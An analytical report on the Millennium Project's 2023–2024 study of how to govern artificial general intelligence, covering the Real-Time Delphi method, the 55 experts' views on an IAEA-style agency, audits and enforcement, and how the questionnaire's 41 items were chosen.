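# The Millennium Project's Real-Time Delphi on the governance of artificial general intelligence

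## The Millennium Project and the Real-Time Delphi method

The Millennium Project is an international network of futures researchers, who study how the coming decades might go and what governments, companies and others could do about it. In 2023 it collected the views of 55 AI experts and public figures on how the world should govern artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that could handle unfamiliar problems at least as well as people do. At the end of that year it opened an online survey, in which 229 people answered at least one question. Participants rated 41 possible requirements for governing AGI and five models of global governance. The Millennium Project published the results in April 2024, and its director later took them to the United Nations.

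The survey was a Real-Time Delphi, in which participants can see one another's answers and change their own until the survey closes. This method considerably affects how informative the published percentages are.

Jerome Glenn and Theodore Gordon set up the Millennium Project in 1996. According to Mindplex Magazine's *The United Nations and our uncertain future* (2023), this followed a three-year feasibility study with the United Nations University. Glenn has long been the executive director. Gordon worked on the earliest Delphi studies in the 1960s and founded a forecasting company, the Futures Group, which he ran for 20 years. The Millennium Project is a network of Nodes, which are national or regional groups of people and institutions. There are more than 70 Nodes, according to the project's web page about the AGI study, *Global Governance of the Transition to Artificial General Intelligence*.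 They did much of the recruiting for the 2023 survey.

An earlier survey gives some idea of how such recruiting works. In 2022 the office of the UN Secretary-General asked the project what futurists thought of his report *Our Common Agenda*, and 189 people from 54 countries gave substantive answers in a Real-Time Delphi. The chair of London Futurists, who wrote the Mindplex article, got his invitation by email and passed it on to the group's members in a newsletter. This reaches many people easily, but gives the organisers only partial control over who joins the panel. In his handbook chapter *The Delphi Method*, Gordon (2016) calls the choice of participants the key to a successful study and warns that finding experts through other experts can turn up cliques.

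### What the study means by AGI

The research team used three terms, which it defined in The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial General Intelligence* (2024).

Artificial narrow intelligence (ANI) is AI with limited purposes. The team's examples include tools that diagnose cancer or drive a car, and the generative AI of 2023, which answers questions, writes code and summarises reports.

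Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a general-purpose AI that can learn, edit its own code and autonomously address novel problems with novel strategies, at least as well as humans do. Given an objective, it could query data sources, phone people and rewrite its own code to gain any abilities it lacked.

Artificial superintelligence (ASI) sets its own goals and acts outside human control, in ways that humans cannot understand.

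Classifying generative AI as "narrow" stretches the word, since a chatbot can answer questions on almost any subject, unlike a cancer detector. But the classification does clarify that participants were rating rules for something beyond the chatbots they already knew. The definition of AGI is also more specific than many, because it requires the system to edit its own code. The Millennium Project uses a looser definition on its later web page, under which AGI could match or exceed human performance across most cognitive domains, with no requirement that it edit its own code.

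In April 2024 the team wrote that AGI did not exist yet and that many experts thought it could within three to five years (2027 to 2029). The later page still describes AGI as a future technology and notes that credible experts disagree about the timing. Neither definition includes a test or a threshold, so two researchers could reasonably disagree about whether a given system qualifies.

### The Delphi method

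Delphi originated at RAND, the think tank in Santa Monica, California, but accounts differ on when. Gordon puts its beginnings in the early 1960s, the Millennium Project in the late 1950s, and Sackman, who wrote a critique of the method at RAND, in the late 1940s. The dates probably differ partly because military work came before the published forecasts, and accounts may not count the same work as the beginning. Skulmoski (2007) quotes the aim of one military exercise, in which experts had to think as a Soviet planner would, choose the best targets in American industry, and estimate how many atomic bombs it would take to cut munitions output by a given amount.

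No one could look up the answer to a question like that, so RAND's researchers had to rely on judgement. Their reasoning, as Gordon tells it, was that experts are more likely than other people to be right about their own field, particularly when they agree. Putting experts in a conference room spoils this, because the loudest voice may win, and people are reluctant to drop an opinion they have already defended in front of their peers. (RAND also studied how best to combine the tips of horse-racing handicappers, whose forecasts it could check within a day.)

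Delphi replaces the meeting with a series of questionnaires. Gordon illustrates it with a panel forecasting the date of a crewed landing on Mars:

1. Each expert gives a date privately.
2. The researchers send round the range of dates and ask the people at either extreme to reconsider or to give their reasons.
3. The researchers condense those reasons, send them out with the new group figure, and invite everyone to reassess and to rebut.
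4. The panel sees the arguments and the group figure once more and answers for the last time.

Four features define the procedure. Participants stay anonymous to one another and answer repeatedly. Between answers they get controlled feedback, meaning that the researchers decide what to pass on and in what form. The result is a statistic, usually a median, rather than a text that everybody signs. In the classical version that Rowe (2001) describes, the panel also chooses the issues. It answers an open-ended first round, and a facilitator turns the replies into a structured questionnaire. The Millennium Project did something similar over two phases with two panels, basing its 2023 questionnaire on the views of the 55 experts.

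The drawback is that one round can easily take three weeks, so three rounds with preparation and analysis take three to four months, and people drop out. RAND's researchers saw early on that computers might help. In *Delphi Process*, Brown (1968) thought it should be possible within a few years to give each expert a console and have a computer calculate the group's response and feed it back to them.

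### How the real-time version works

It took rather longer than a few years. Gordon and Pease, in *RT Delphi* (2006), presented a Delphi without rounds, and tried it on a question from the Millennium Project's own work: which strategies deserve priority against terrorism by a single deranged individual. Adam Pease, Gordon's co-author, runs a software company. From the descriptions that Gordon and the Millennium Project have published since, the process goes like this:

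1. A participant opens a questionnaire on a website, types in ratings and, ideally, the reasons for them, and submits.
2. The server stores the answers and recalculates the group's average or median at once.
3. The participant sees the group's figure and the reasons that everyone else has given so far, without names.
4. The participant can change an answer there and then, or come back in a minute or a month. On each return the form reappears with the earlier answers filled in, next to group figures that may have moved.
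5. At the deadline the organisers close the site. Whatever answer each person last left there is the one that counts.

Some versions show the distribution of answers as well as the average. Gordon describes a display that divides the range between the lowest and highest answers into five equal bands and counts the answers in each. In his example, 60 people gave answers averaging 46.58, and the bands, from lowest to highest, held 14, 18, 13, 13 and 2 answers. The display shows that the answers did not cluster around the average.

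In an invented example, nine people have rated the proposal "Developers must report serious AI accidents to a regulator within three days" on a scale from 1 to 10. Their ratings are 10, 9, 9, 8, 8, 7, 5, 4 and 3, which average 7.0. A lawyer joins and gives it a 4, because nobody can establish the cause of an accident in three days. Her screen now shows an average of 6.7 and a list of comments. In one of them, another participant points out that a first report need only state that something happened, and that the causes can follow later. A week later she returns to the form, where her 4 is still saved, decides that the comment answers her objection, and changes her rating to 9. The average rises to 7.2. The next person to join sees 7.2 and cannot tell that it was ever lower. The engineer who gave the 3 on the first day never returns to read the comment, so his rating goes into the final result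 unchanged.

The April 2024 report gives only the share of respondents who chose 9 or 10 for each of its 41 items, not averages. In the example, the lawyer's change of mind raises that share from 30% to 40%. If she had moved from 4 to 8, she would have largely come to support the proposal, but the share would have stayed at 30%. Gordon's handbook calls for a median and a measure of how widely opinions vary, often the range that holds the middle half of the answers.

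Real-Time Delphi leaves two of Delphi's four features intact or nearly intact. *Multi-Round compared to Real-Time Delphi for consensus in core outcome set* (Quirke, Healy and colleagues, 2021), the protocol for a medical trial, notes that participants remain anonymous and can still answer repeatedly if the organisers encourage them to return. The other two features change more. Feedback arrives after each answer instead of between rounds, and the group statistic covers only the people who have answered so far.

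The two versions also differ in how they present participants' reasons, though this gets less attention. In the RAND version, the researchers rewrote the reasons for extreme opinions so that each had equal weight and nobody could win by eloquence. In Gordon's real-time version, participants read each other's reasons without a summarising step, so a well-written comment presumably keeps its advantage.

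### Does it give the same results as rounds?

Gordon, who invented the Real-Time Delphi, reported in *Energy forecasts using a “Roundless” approach to running a Delphi study* (2007) that an early Millennium Project survey on energy had produced information as rich as the slower conventional method would have. Gnatzy and colleagues compared the two methods in 2011 and found no significant differences, but their surveys had different participants and were run at different times and in different places.

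Quirke, Battin and colleagues (2023), in *Multi-Round versus Real-Time Delphi survey approach for achieving consensus*, tried to fix that with a randomised trial. Their panel of parents, clinicians and researchers had to choose which outcomes to measure in every trial of treatments for neonatal encephalopathy, a brain disorder of newborns. They randomly assigned 111 people to a three-round Delphi and 111 to a real-time one. Both groups rated the importance of the same outcomes, 92 by the end, on a nine-point scale.

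The real-time survey had a completion rate of 83%, compared with 54% for the three-round survey. It also took 14 weeks instead of 20. The two groups reached the same verdict (include, exclude or undecided) on 67 of the 92 outcomes.

In the trial's list of verdicts, the real-time group placed 23 of those 25 higher than the round-based group did, and two lower. It voted 65 outcomes in, while the round-based group voted in 50. The difference could come from chance in who landed in which group, from the 51 people who never finished the rounds, or from seeing other people's approval straight after every answer. The trial can't separate these explanations. The AGI survey also consists of approval ratings, and its real-time format might have pushed them upwards.

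In the real-time survey, about 86% of scores from participants who joined after the first 17 stayed the same, even though the software showed the group's ratings immediately after each answer and the organisers emailed people to invite them back. Quirke and colleagues conclude that opinions converged better in the real-time survey than in the round-based one, but this seems to rest on the minority of scores that changed. Across all scores, the standard deviation (a measure of spread) fell from 1.92 to 1.87 in the real-time survey, which was not statistically significant, and from 2.17 to 2.08 in the round-based survey, which was statistically significant.

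### Known weaknesses, and what defenders reply

The most obvious worry is that the first people to respond set the figures that later people see. Steiner, who helped develop a real-time Delphi platform, accepts in *Modifying the Delphi method with continuous real-time data analysis* (2026) that participants respond to slightly different group data depending on when they arrive. His software lets organisers hide the results until a chosen number of people have finished. As a similar precaution, Quirke and colleagues had 17 people answer before anyone saw feedback, but they still found that the order of joining made a difference. Among people who revised a score, the first to join moved about 78% of the way from their original score to the group's final average, while the last moved all the way.

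Late joiners see an average that is already close to the final one, so anyone who moves towards it will also end up near the final average. The result shows that people who revise their scores tend to move towards the group, but it doesn't show that the first 17 determined the group's final average. They can't have had much influence, since most scores never changed.

Participants who never return are a more serious problem for the AGI study. If most participants answer once and leave, the result is an ordinary opinion poll with comments, and the 2024 report does not give the number of people who revised an answer. Quirke and colleagues reply that compulsory second and third rounds changed scores very little, so there was little to gain from forcing people to reconsider. That is a fair defence of the real-time format against the round-based one, but a poor defence of Delphi itself, because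 the purpose of the feedback was to make people think again.

Evidence is mixed on whether consensus in a Delphi study indicates accuracy. A 1991 review by Fred Woudenberg found that Delphi was no more accurate than other methods and that its consensus came from pressure on people with extreme views. RAND's own experiments were more encouraging. Dalkey reported in *Experiments in Group Prediction* that opinions converged over the rounds and that accuracy also improved where he could check the answers.

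Gordon agrees that people with extreme opinions have to work harder, and that those who don't hold them strongly may give them up rather than write out their reasons. He thinks Delphi is probably no more accurate about the future than any expert. The forecast he and Olaf Helmer published in 1964, with 82 panelists, was right about oral contraceptives and organ transplants but wrong about controlled fusion power and a crewed landing on Mars. He makes the narrower claim that there is no better way to collect and combine expert opinions, and that a clear record of why people disagree is now more valuable to many researchers than a consensus.

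Agreement in the AGI study shows what the panel wanted, but not whether the panel was right. Dalkey could test accuracy because his questions had answers he could verify, but a question like "Should a UN agency certify national licences for AGI?" has no such answer. The panel's agreement also doesn't show what AI experts in general want. Gordon writes that a Delphi panel's results do not predict the views of a larger population, or even those of another Delphi panel.

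### The phases of the study

- 2023: In Phase 1 the Millennium Project put 22 questions to 55 experts from the US, China, the UK, the European Union, Canada and Russia. The Dubai Future Foundation and the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from advanced technology, paid for it, according to The Millennium Project's *Future AI* (2026).
- 15 November to 31 December 2023: The Real-Time Delphi of Phase 2 was open.
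- April 2024: The Millennium Project published the Phase 2 report, with the ratings, a selection of comments and a list of recommendations.
- By 2026: For Phase 3, five authors, Glenn among them, had written scenarios of AGI governance up to 2035, ranging from failure to success.

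## 2021 to August 2023: 22 questions put to 55 experts

The Phase 1 questions come from a talk Glenn gave in October 2021 to the foresight community of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries. The study itself began in December 2022, when The Millennium Project announced two first steps: a small, unsolicited grant from the Future of Life Institute and a contract for Glenn to write a paper on AGI for the European Commission. The Commission wanted the paper as input for the 2025–2027 plan of Horizon Europe, the EU's research funding programme.

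Glenn's paper *Artificial General Intelligence Issues and Opportunities* came out in February 2023. His main argument was that governments had to start work on a treaty and an agency to enforce it right away, because setting them up could take ten, twenty or more years and some experts thought AGI possible within ten to twenty. He also thought that ASI would most likely develop out of AGI, so people could influence ASI only through the conditions they set for AGI beforehand, such as its values, its off-switch and the audits it has to pass.

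Glenn used the same estimate to answer the worry that early rules would stifle AGI. Rules would take ten years or more to come into force, so developers would have at least that long to work without them. But if AGI arrived at the early end of his range, the rules would come too late.

He listed seven possible governance models, with a weakness for each:

| Model | Weakness, according to Glenn |
|---|---|
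| An agency with enforcement powers, like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) or the World Trade Organization | Easy to understand, but probably too static for AGI |
| A scientific panel like the UN's climate panel, alongside treaties | Has not led to a governance system for climate change |
| An online "collective intelligence" system that governs by informing people | No proof that information alone would be enough |
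| Global coordinating committees, backed by national sanctions, court rulings and insurance premiums | Too many ways for developers to avoid the standards |
| International technical standards as the basis for audits and licences | All countries would have to ratify them |
| Different parts of the job for different existing UN and trade bodies | Likely to happen in part, but would not cover every AGI system |
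| A decentralised, semi-autonomous TransInstitution, meaning a body that governments, businesses, universities and non-governmental organisations run jointly | Perhaps the most effective, but the hardest to establish because the concepts are new |

Each model gets only a sentence or two in the paper, so these are first impressions and not the result of any analysis.

### From Glenn's list to the 22 questions

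The paper also contains 13 questions about future AGI, nine of which reappear in the Phase 1 list in much the same words. One that doesn't reappear is how far AGI leaders and other stakeholders agree on how to frame the governance issues.

The project's AGI team had nine members, including Glenn, Gordon and four chairs or co-chairs of the Nodes in China, Bulgaria, Venezuela and the UK. Paul Werbos, a retired programme director at the US National Science Foundation, was both a team member and one of the 55 respondents. Another member, Amara Angelica, was an editor at Mindplex, which belongs to SingularityNET, a company that runs a decentralised network of AI programs. SingularityNET's chief executive, Ben Goertzel, has more answers in the Phase 1 report than anyone else.

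In The Millennium Project's *Transition from Artificial Narrow (ANI) to Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Governance* (2023), the questions fall into four groups, with a final question about anything the others had missed:

- **Origin (3 questions):** how AI might develop into AGI, what could happen if nobody governs this well, and which initial conditions might prevent a harmful ASI.
- **Values (3 questions):** which values AGI needs beyond those already agreed for AI, which should come first in a treaty, and how to achieve alignment, meaning that an AI system's goals match what people want.
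- **Governance (8 questions):** how to cooperate during an arms race, which models could work, what harm governance itself might do. One asks, "Should future AGIs be assigned rights?"
- **Control (7 questions):** enforcement, audits, organised crime, war, and also "How will quantum computing affect AGI control?"

Some questions rest on assumptions that respondents might have wanted to dispute. Question 17 presupposes that AGI audits would have to be continuous and covers only how to handle the values in them. The assumption comes from the February paper, where Glenn reasoned that a yearly audit is no use for a system that can rewrite its code at any time.

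Question 15 exists in three versions. On the project's web page, it is about what enforcement powers would make an international AGI treaty effective. The main text of the Phase 1 report has a UN convention in place of the treaty, and a presentation from November 2023 has a UN agency. These are different questions, because someone could want tough enforcement of a treaty between the US and China and see no use for a UN agency.

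### How the team collected the answers

In that presentation, The Millennium Project (2023) told its planning committee that it had interviewed about 25 people and "documented" another 30. The Millennium Project's Phase 1 report, *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence* (2023), adds that some experts gave interviews, some wrote their answers, and the team took the views of others from statements they had made online. The experts could choose which questions to answer.

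The team put its questions directly to perhaps half of the 55 experts. For the rest, it took statements they had made elsewhere and filed each under the question it seemed to fit. The list of experts marks OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, as "via YouTube and OpenAI Blog". The answer from Microsoft's Eric Horvitz comes from a paper he co-wrote about GPT-4. Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is on the list, but no answer appears under his name.

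The choice of quotation affects how an expert's views come across. Emerj, a research firm whose head, Dan Faggella, was one of the 55, later published its own selection of quotations under question 7, some from the report and others from interviews and publications elsewhere. For Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell, it used different passages from those in the report. Bengio may well hold both views, but the report quotes him stressing that China will probably negotiate, while Emerj's article quotes him calling for external audits and a strongly enforced treaty.

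ChatGPT's answers also appear beside the experts' under questions 19 and 21, though it isn't one of the 55. Its answer to question 19 recommends a "pause command" that traces how, by whom and when an AGI made a bad decision, and warns that patches could build up and cause anomalies of their own. Glenn's February paper contains the same idea and warning in nearly the same words. The prompt probably included Glenn's text.

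Few people answered the questions that matter most for the later Delphi. Of the 55 experts, 31 answered question 1, on how AI might develop. Fifteen answered question 7 (international cooperation), 15 answered question 8 (options for governance), seven answered question 15 (enforcement), and five answered question 17 (continuous audits). Goertzel answered 21 of the 22 questions and an anonymous retired OECD specialist in existential risk from AGI answered 19, so their answers take up a large part of the governance chapters.

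Two of the 55, Max Tegmark and Jaan Tallinn, came from the Future of Life Institute, which funded Phase 1 together with the Dubai Future Foundation. Both argued in their answers for a pause in work on systems more powerful than GPT-4. Their tie to a funder is a conflict of interest, but it probably had little effect on the material about governance models, because neither has an answer under questions 7, 8, 15 or 17.

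### Timing and alignment

The experts' estimates of when AGI might arrive differed by decades. Bart Selman of Cornell thought general AI possible by 2025, and the retired OECD specialist thought AGI or even ASI could come within one to five years. Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped found modern AI, guessed 20 years or less and would not rule out five. Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, thought the missing ideas would take at least a decade to emerge and perhaps another decade to work at the scale of AGI.

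Goertzel thought that alignment was already solved in theory. He argued that a chatbot asked what an ethical person would do almost always answers correctly, and that the hard part is getting governments and large companies to use AI for anything but their own dominance. Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, who had worked on alignment for ten years and given up, held that a superintelligence would always know what people want and that the whole difficulty is making it care. Goertzel's example doesn't answer this, because a system that can describe ethical behaviour need not behave ethically.

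These positions lead to different policies. If powerful institutions are the problem, another powerful institution could make it worse, and Goertzel wanted AGI under decentralised control instead. If nobody knows how to align AGI, developers should stop, as Yudkowsky concluded. Russell made a less drastic proposal, for systems that remain uncertain about what people want and would therefore ask before doing anything potentially harmful and let people switch them off.

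### Should there be an IAEA for AGI?

The respondents' favourite comparison was the IAEA, which promotes peaceful nuclear energy and inspects nuclear sites for signs of weapons work. Gary Marcus, a retired New York University professor, wanted a well-funded global body like it. Without one, he feared, 193 jurisdictions would each make their own rules and require their own training of the models, though their governments had little expertise in AI. He thought this would hurt companies as well as the public.

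Russell thought that something like the IAEA "would be a start". He expected governments would eventually have to regulate computer hardware too, so that chips cannot run code that isn't certifiably safe.

Lambert Hogenhout, who was responsible for data and emerging technologies at the UN Secretariat, thought that an AI agency would be much harder to set up than the IAEA, and he gave three differences:

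1. Atomic bombs already existed when governments created the IAEA, and several countries had them. Nobody knows what AI will be able to do in five or ten years. Nuclear work also needs rare materials and special equipment, whereas AI researchers share their methods openly and many people have access to the hardware, so someone could build a system more or less unnoticed.
2. Nuclear energy and nuclear bombs are clearly distinct. AI has many uses with grey areas between them, so countries will find it harder to agree on which ones are unacceptable.
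3. Military use may not be the main risk of AI. The agency would have to solve a problem that no one has clearly defined.

Hogenhout still thought an agency could do some good, and that the ethical recommendations UN members agreed on in 2021 would give it a starting point.

His first difference depends on whether AGI requires a huge increase in scale or could come from better algorithms on existing computers, an issue the retired OECD specialist raised under question 1. If it requires scale, regulators need to watch only a few AI companies, cloud providers and chip makers, so an IAEA for AGI looks feasible and Russell's hardware rule would help. If better algorithms are enough, regulators have to police a very large number of people, and an IAEA for AGI looks close to hopeless.

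A respondent from a Chinese technology association said that governments largely control nuclear technology, whereas companies such as Microsoft and Google hold most of the AI. The respondent therefore wanted companies to have the same rights as governments in the negotiations.

### Trust, verification and audits

Irakli Beridze works on AI at the UN's crime and justice research institute. He thought any agreement had to start at the UN, with all the major AGI countries and the private sector negotiating it. He cited the Chemical Weapons Convention as a precedent for including industry. Countries will keep to a treaty only if they trust its verification, so he wanted verification in the treaty from the beginning and a new international organisation to certify the auditing firms and their software. He advised negotiators to study the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, but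 thought none of them could simply be copied.

Bengio wanted binding regulation "beyond voluntary guidelines", with independent audits and a ban on building or deploying systems with unacceptable risks, as regulators do with medicines, transport and nuclear plants. He was fairly hopeful about China, which had regulated AI faster than anyone else, and he noted that the superpowers signed nuclear treaties during the Cold War because each stood to lose more by not signing.

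Francesca Rossi, who led IBM's work on AI ethics, also supported audits but wanted them to cover how people use an AI system, not research and development. Restrictions on research could slow the work that shows how to align AI. Auditing only use makes sense for a diagnostic tool, where the harm depends on who uses it and for what. It works less well for AGI as the study defines it, since a system that acts autonomously and edits its own code could do harm before anyone uses it.

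Nobody who answered question 17 argued that continuous audits are technically impossible. Goertzel considered them a problem but "not an incredibly hard technical problem", and said his company TrueAGI was working on them. A respondent from the Russian Academy of Sciences thought that existing tests for machine-learning models would be enough, perhaps run at independent centres around the world. The five answers, one of them from someone developing such audits, are weak evidence for a proposal that later became central to the study.

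### The case against heavy regulation

David Kelley of AGI Lab, a small research group, opposed all AI regulation. He wanted everyone to have AGI as soon as possible and thought researchers should create their own oversight. He gave little argument for this beyond a theory of ethics that his lab bases its systems on.

Goertzel had more reasons. Governments are too slow for AI, he thought, and large corporations would capture any heavy-handed rules and use them to shut everyone else out. Intelligence agencies would ignore the rules in any case. He preferred voluntary agreements among companies and researchers, which can change faster, although he expected companies to break those as well. He did see some value in treaties against using AI to kill or spy on people, even if countries often violate them. (SingularityNET would benefit if policy favoured decentralised AI.)

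Pedro Domingos of the University of Washington objected that policymakers don't understand the technology and that they listen to the people it threatens instead of those who produce it. He gave the EU's data protection law as an example of rules that do more harm than good, but offered no evidence of the harm. He thought the biggest danger was incompetent AI making bad decisions today, and the remedy was to make it smarter. He still wanted governments to supervise companies' AI systems, but by using AI systems to do it, since any fixed law will wrongly forbid some things and wrongly allow others.

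The respondent from the Russian Academy of Sciences worried that countries could capture a "global" system, since whoever designs it could quietly build it to preserve the position of the current leader in AI and raise barriers for everybody else. A Russian has an obvious reason to raise this concern, but it doesn't depend on nationality. For example, a licensing scheme with expensive audits would cost a newcomer relatively more than an established US company. Neither Marcus nor Russell addressed the problem in the answers the report attributes to them.

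### How much force?

The retired OECD specialist went furthest on enforcement, calling in answer to question 15 for "ultimate and absolute enforcement powers", including the right to invade a country and replace its leaders if that is the only way to stop it from building something that endangers all humanity. The respondent argued that a governance system cannot tolerate a single violation, because one unaligned ASI could cause human extinction, and that even airlines and nuclear power plants do not achieve that level of reliability.

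The same respondent thought the greatest risk of governing AGI was that someone would take over the governing body and use it for other ends. The respondent therefore wanted the body to deal only with existential risk and leave everything else to states. But a power strong enough to invade any country would be hard to confine to that mandate, and the respondent admitted that the necessary safeguards don't exist yet.

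Goertzel agreed that controlling AGI worldwide would require a police state like the one in Orwell's *1984*, because AGI runs on ordinary computers and will need fewer of them as the technology improves. He saw this as a reason not to attempt such control.

The other five answers to question 15 were milder. Yudong Yang of Alibaba proposed inspections, fines and sanctions. A respondent at a Chinese institute of international relations wanted to rely on Interpol and international criminal law. Karl Schroeder, a science fiction author, suggested requiring all AI hardware to contain a chip with unalterable code. Beridze repeated his call for verification, and Juan Del Ser, a Spanish AI researcher, wanted monitoring and audit certificates that are valid everywhere.

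### The press release

The project announced the report on 22 August 2023 in a release, *Global cooperation urgently needed to govern risks of advanced AI* (2023), which leaves out much of this disagreement. Two of its key findings are that international cooperation is essential and that governance may need extraordinary enforcement powers, "potentially including military capabilities". The second rests mostly on the retired OECD specialist's answers. The release acknowledges that limits on research are controversial and that governance should not stifle AI's benefits, but it doesn't mention that several respondents opposed most regulation. It includes Goertzel's remark that who controls AGI matters more than a list of ethics, but not his view that governments shouldn't be in control.

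The release names Altman, Bill Gates and Elon Musk among the experts. None of them has an answer under questions 7, 8, 15 or 17, although Musk called for government oversight elsewhere in the report. In the report, OpenAI's co-founder Ilya Sutskever thinks that "next token prediction could surpass human intelligence", a claim about one technique, predicting the next piece of text. The release changes "next token prediction" to "the next advance".

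Glenn used the release to call for a UN convention and a UN AGI Agency. Beridze had said in his answers that, as far as he knew, nobody was talking about either yet. Some respondents supported an international body, but the specific proposal came from Glenn and the project. The February paper had ranked a different model as potentially the most effective.

Four weeks later, Heinonen and Pättikangas (2023), two futures researchers in Finland, took nearly the opposite message from the same report. In *International Governance Issues of the Transition from Artificial Narrow Intelligence*, they presented "AGI development itself should not be regulated" as the message of many respondents. About half a dozen of the 55 argued something like this. The view may have seemed so common because two of them, Goertzel and Kelley, answered question after question.

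### Why nobody can count the views

Under questions 7 and 8, Marcus, Russell and Yang recommended a body like the IAEA, and Hogenhout did so with reservations. They make up 7% of the 55 experts, or 18% of the 22 who answered either question. Neither figure is a good measure of support for such a body, because the other 18 who answered were not asked to say yes or no to one, and most of the remaining 33 said nothing about governance models. Hinton's silence on question 8 could mean that he had no opinion, that he chose not to answer, or that the team found no suitable quotation.

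The team also picked the 55 experts itself, so even a complete set of answers would describe only those 55, as with a Delphi panel. Finnish researchers who discussed the report with Heinonen and Pättikangas complained that the respondents were overwhelmingly male and mostly from the US or China, and asked whether people from the Global South or the Nordic welfare states would see things differently. Six of the 55 worked at Chinese organisations and two at Russian ones. Five of these eight were anonymous, so readers can't check their expertise.

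A collection like this is still useful for finding proposals and objections. Goertzel's long answers help with this, because an argument against regulation is worth recording even if only one person makes it. To learn how many people supported each proposal, the team needed a fixed list that everyone could rate, and it wrote one for Phase 2.

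## November and December 2023: the questionnaire and who answered it

In the Phase 1 report, The Millennium Project described its planned Delphi as an assessment of the most important unresolved questions about managing AGI. The questionnaire it put online on 15 November 2023 instead asked participants to rate 41 requirements that the team had already worded, so the results depend heavily on which requirements the team included.

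In the Phase 2 report, The Millennium Project gives no rule for reducing nearly 60 pages of answers to 41 items, such as a minimum number of experts supporting each one. But the wording of some items is close enough to Phase 1 to show where they probably came from.

### Where the items came from

Beridze's advice to study the treaties on nuclear, chemical and biological weapons became an item about learning from their verification mechanisms when designing a UN AGI Agency. He had added that all three have major drawbacks as models for AI, which the item leaves out. (The biological weapons treaty has no formal verification system, so there is less to learn from it than the item implies.)

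Yudong Yang of Alibaba had recommended audits and oversight bodies so that people develop and use AI in line with "societal values and priorities". An item on certification uses the same phrase, but it makes the audits continuous and ties them to national licences certified by a UN agency, two ideas that were not in Yang's answer.

Another item proposes audit software inside the AGI that pauses it after an unexpected or undesired action and triggers an evaluation of how and why it failed or caused harm. ChatGPT's answer in the Phase 1 report describes such a system in almost the same words. The idea may well be Glenn's, since he had already suggested a pause command in his February paper. An item about criteria for when an AGI may act alone and when to check with humans also closely matches ChatGPT's answer. The invitation described the questionnaire as drawing on interviews and statements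 of 55 experts and didn't mention ChatGPT.

Goertzel had the most obvious influence. One item requires an AGI to have a "rich self-reflective and compassionate capability", which is his phrase. He had also argued that AGI should grow as the Internet and Linux did, with anyone free to take part. One of the five governance models is an AGI that, like the Internet, no one owns. It would emerge from the interactions of many developers "like SingularityNet", the company he runs. This is the only company named in any of the models, and participants who liked or disliked it may have rated the model accordingly.

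Two other models resemble ones that Glenn had listed in February. One is the TransInstitution, his favourite, in partnership with a system of narrow AIs. The other divides the job among existing UN and trade bodies, with a UN AGI Agency in charge of them. The IAEA, the Phase 1 respondents' favourite comparison, has no model of its own, though the UN AGI Agency is fairly close.

The questionnaire leaves out some well-known proposals from Phase 1. No item calls for a pause in developing more powerful systems, as Tegmark and Tallinn had, or for chips that won't run uncertified code, as Russell had. Rossi's suggestion to audit the use of AI instead of the technology is also missing, as are the voluntary agreements that Goertzel preferred to regulation. The lack of a pause item makes it less likely that the Future of Life Institute, which helped pay for Phase 1, steered the questionnaire towards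 its own position. But without that item, the results can't show whether participants would have preferred a pause to licensing.

### What participants had to rate

The form, as the Phase 2 report presents it, had three parts:

- **Six blocks of items.** These contain the 41 requirements, which participants rated on a scale up to 10. There are really three questions, each asked twice with different items: how to design a UN AGI Agency that certifies national licensing, what its certification should cover, and which rules an AGI governance system should include.
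- **Five governance models.** Participants rated how effective each would be, from "very low" to "very high", with "50/50" in the middle.
- **One open question.** Participants could describe a global governance model that they thought would work.

Participants could also comment on every block and model, and their comments show that they used the ten-point scale in different ways. One participant liked the idea of UN governance software in every AGI but gave it a 7 because it seemed unrealistic. In another comment, a participant gave a 7 to an AGI's ability to distinguish how people act from how they should act, doubting that this was realistic but wanting people to strive for it. The same participant gave a 10 to monitoring for early signs of ASI, mostly to make the necessary discussions more likely.

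These ratings mix how desirable something is, how feasible it is, and how much attention the participant wants it to get. Only 9s and 10s count towards the top-rating share, so a participant who gives an item a 7 because it seems unrealistic affects that share in the same way as one who rejects the item.

One item combines supervision of an AGI's self-improvement with supervision of its self-replication, and a participant asked for them to be separated. Four items deal with off-switches or automatic shutdown in slightly different ways, so the list contains fewer than 41 distinct ideas. One block includes a rating for "Others" but doesn't indicate what people were rating.

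### What the questions take for granted

Four of the six blocks cover how a UN AGI Agency should certify national licensing, but no item covers whether such an agency should exist.

Suppose a participant thinks a UN agency would be slow, political and useless. She still gives the item "Agile enough to anticipate and adapt to changes in AGI" a 10, because if an agency has to exist, she wants it to be agile. Another participant, who has wanted a UN agency for years, also gives it a 10. You can't tell from their ratings that they disagree about the agency.

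The model questions partly make up for this. In one, respondents rate how effective a system led by a UN AGI Agency would be, and a sceptic can answer "very low". But effectiveness isn't the same as desirability either, because someone might expect a powerful agency to work and still dislike it. Some sceptics also objected in the comments. One wrote that the UN is not trustworthy and that few people would take such a system seriously.

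The questions also cover only nonmilitary AGI. This makes agreement easier, since governments are unlikely to let UN inspectors examine their weapons systems, but it leaves out some of the most dangerous uses. One participant asked how a civilian agency could stop military agencies from spreading AGI. Another saw a contradiction between licensing only nonmilitary systems and the item on preventing an arms race.

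It isn't entirely clear which systems participants had in mind. The invitation, The Millennium Project's *AGI global governance Real-Time Delphi* (2023), defines AGI as an AI that can create new strategies for new problems at least as well as humans. This shorter definition leaves out self-editing and autonomy, the main reasons for auditing an AGI continuously. A participant who had only this definition in mind might reasonably have thought a yearly inspection was enough.

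### How people got in

The Millennium Project recruited participants through its Nodes and other contacts. On 20 November it also posted the invitation, including the access code, on its website. The invitation said that readers had been recommended for their experience, but anyone who found the page could enter an email address and the code and start rating.

The project wanted answers from AGI experts, politicians, international lawyers, ethicists and futurists, especially people who would write their countries' regulations. Participants could answer only the questions they felt comfortable with. The project promised not to attach names to answers unless people signed their comments, and to list all respondents in the report unless they objected.

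An open invitation lets in people whom the organisers don't know, and the Nodes alone might have produced an even narrower panel. But nobody knows how many people saw the invitation, so the response rate can't be calculated, and the people most interested in AGI governance were presumably the most likely to take the time to answer.

### The counts

In the Phase 2 report, The Millennium Project says that 338 people from 65 countries signed in and 229 of them gave at least one answer. It says the other 113 only wanted to look at the questionnaire. But 338 minus 229 is 109, so at least one of the three numbers must be wrong. The difference is too small to matter for the results.

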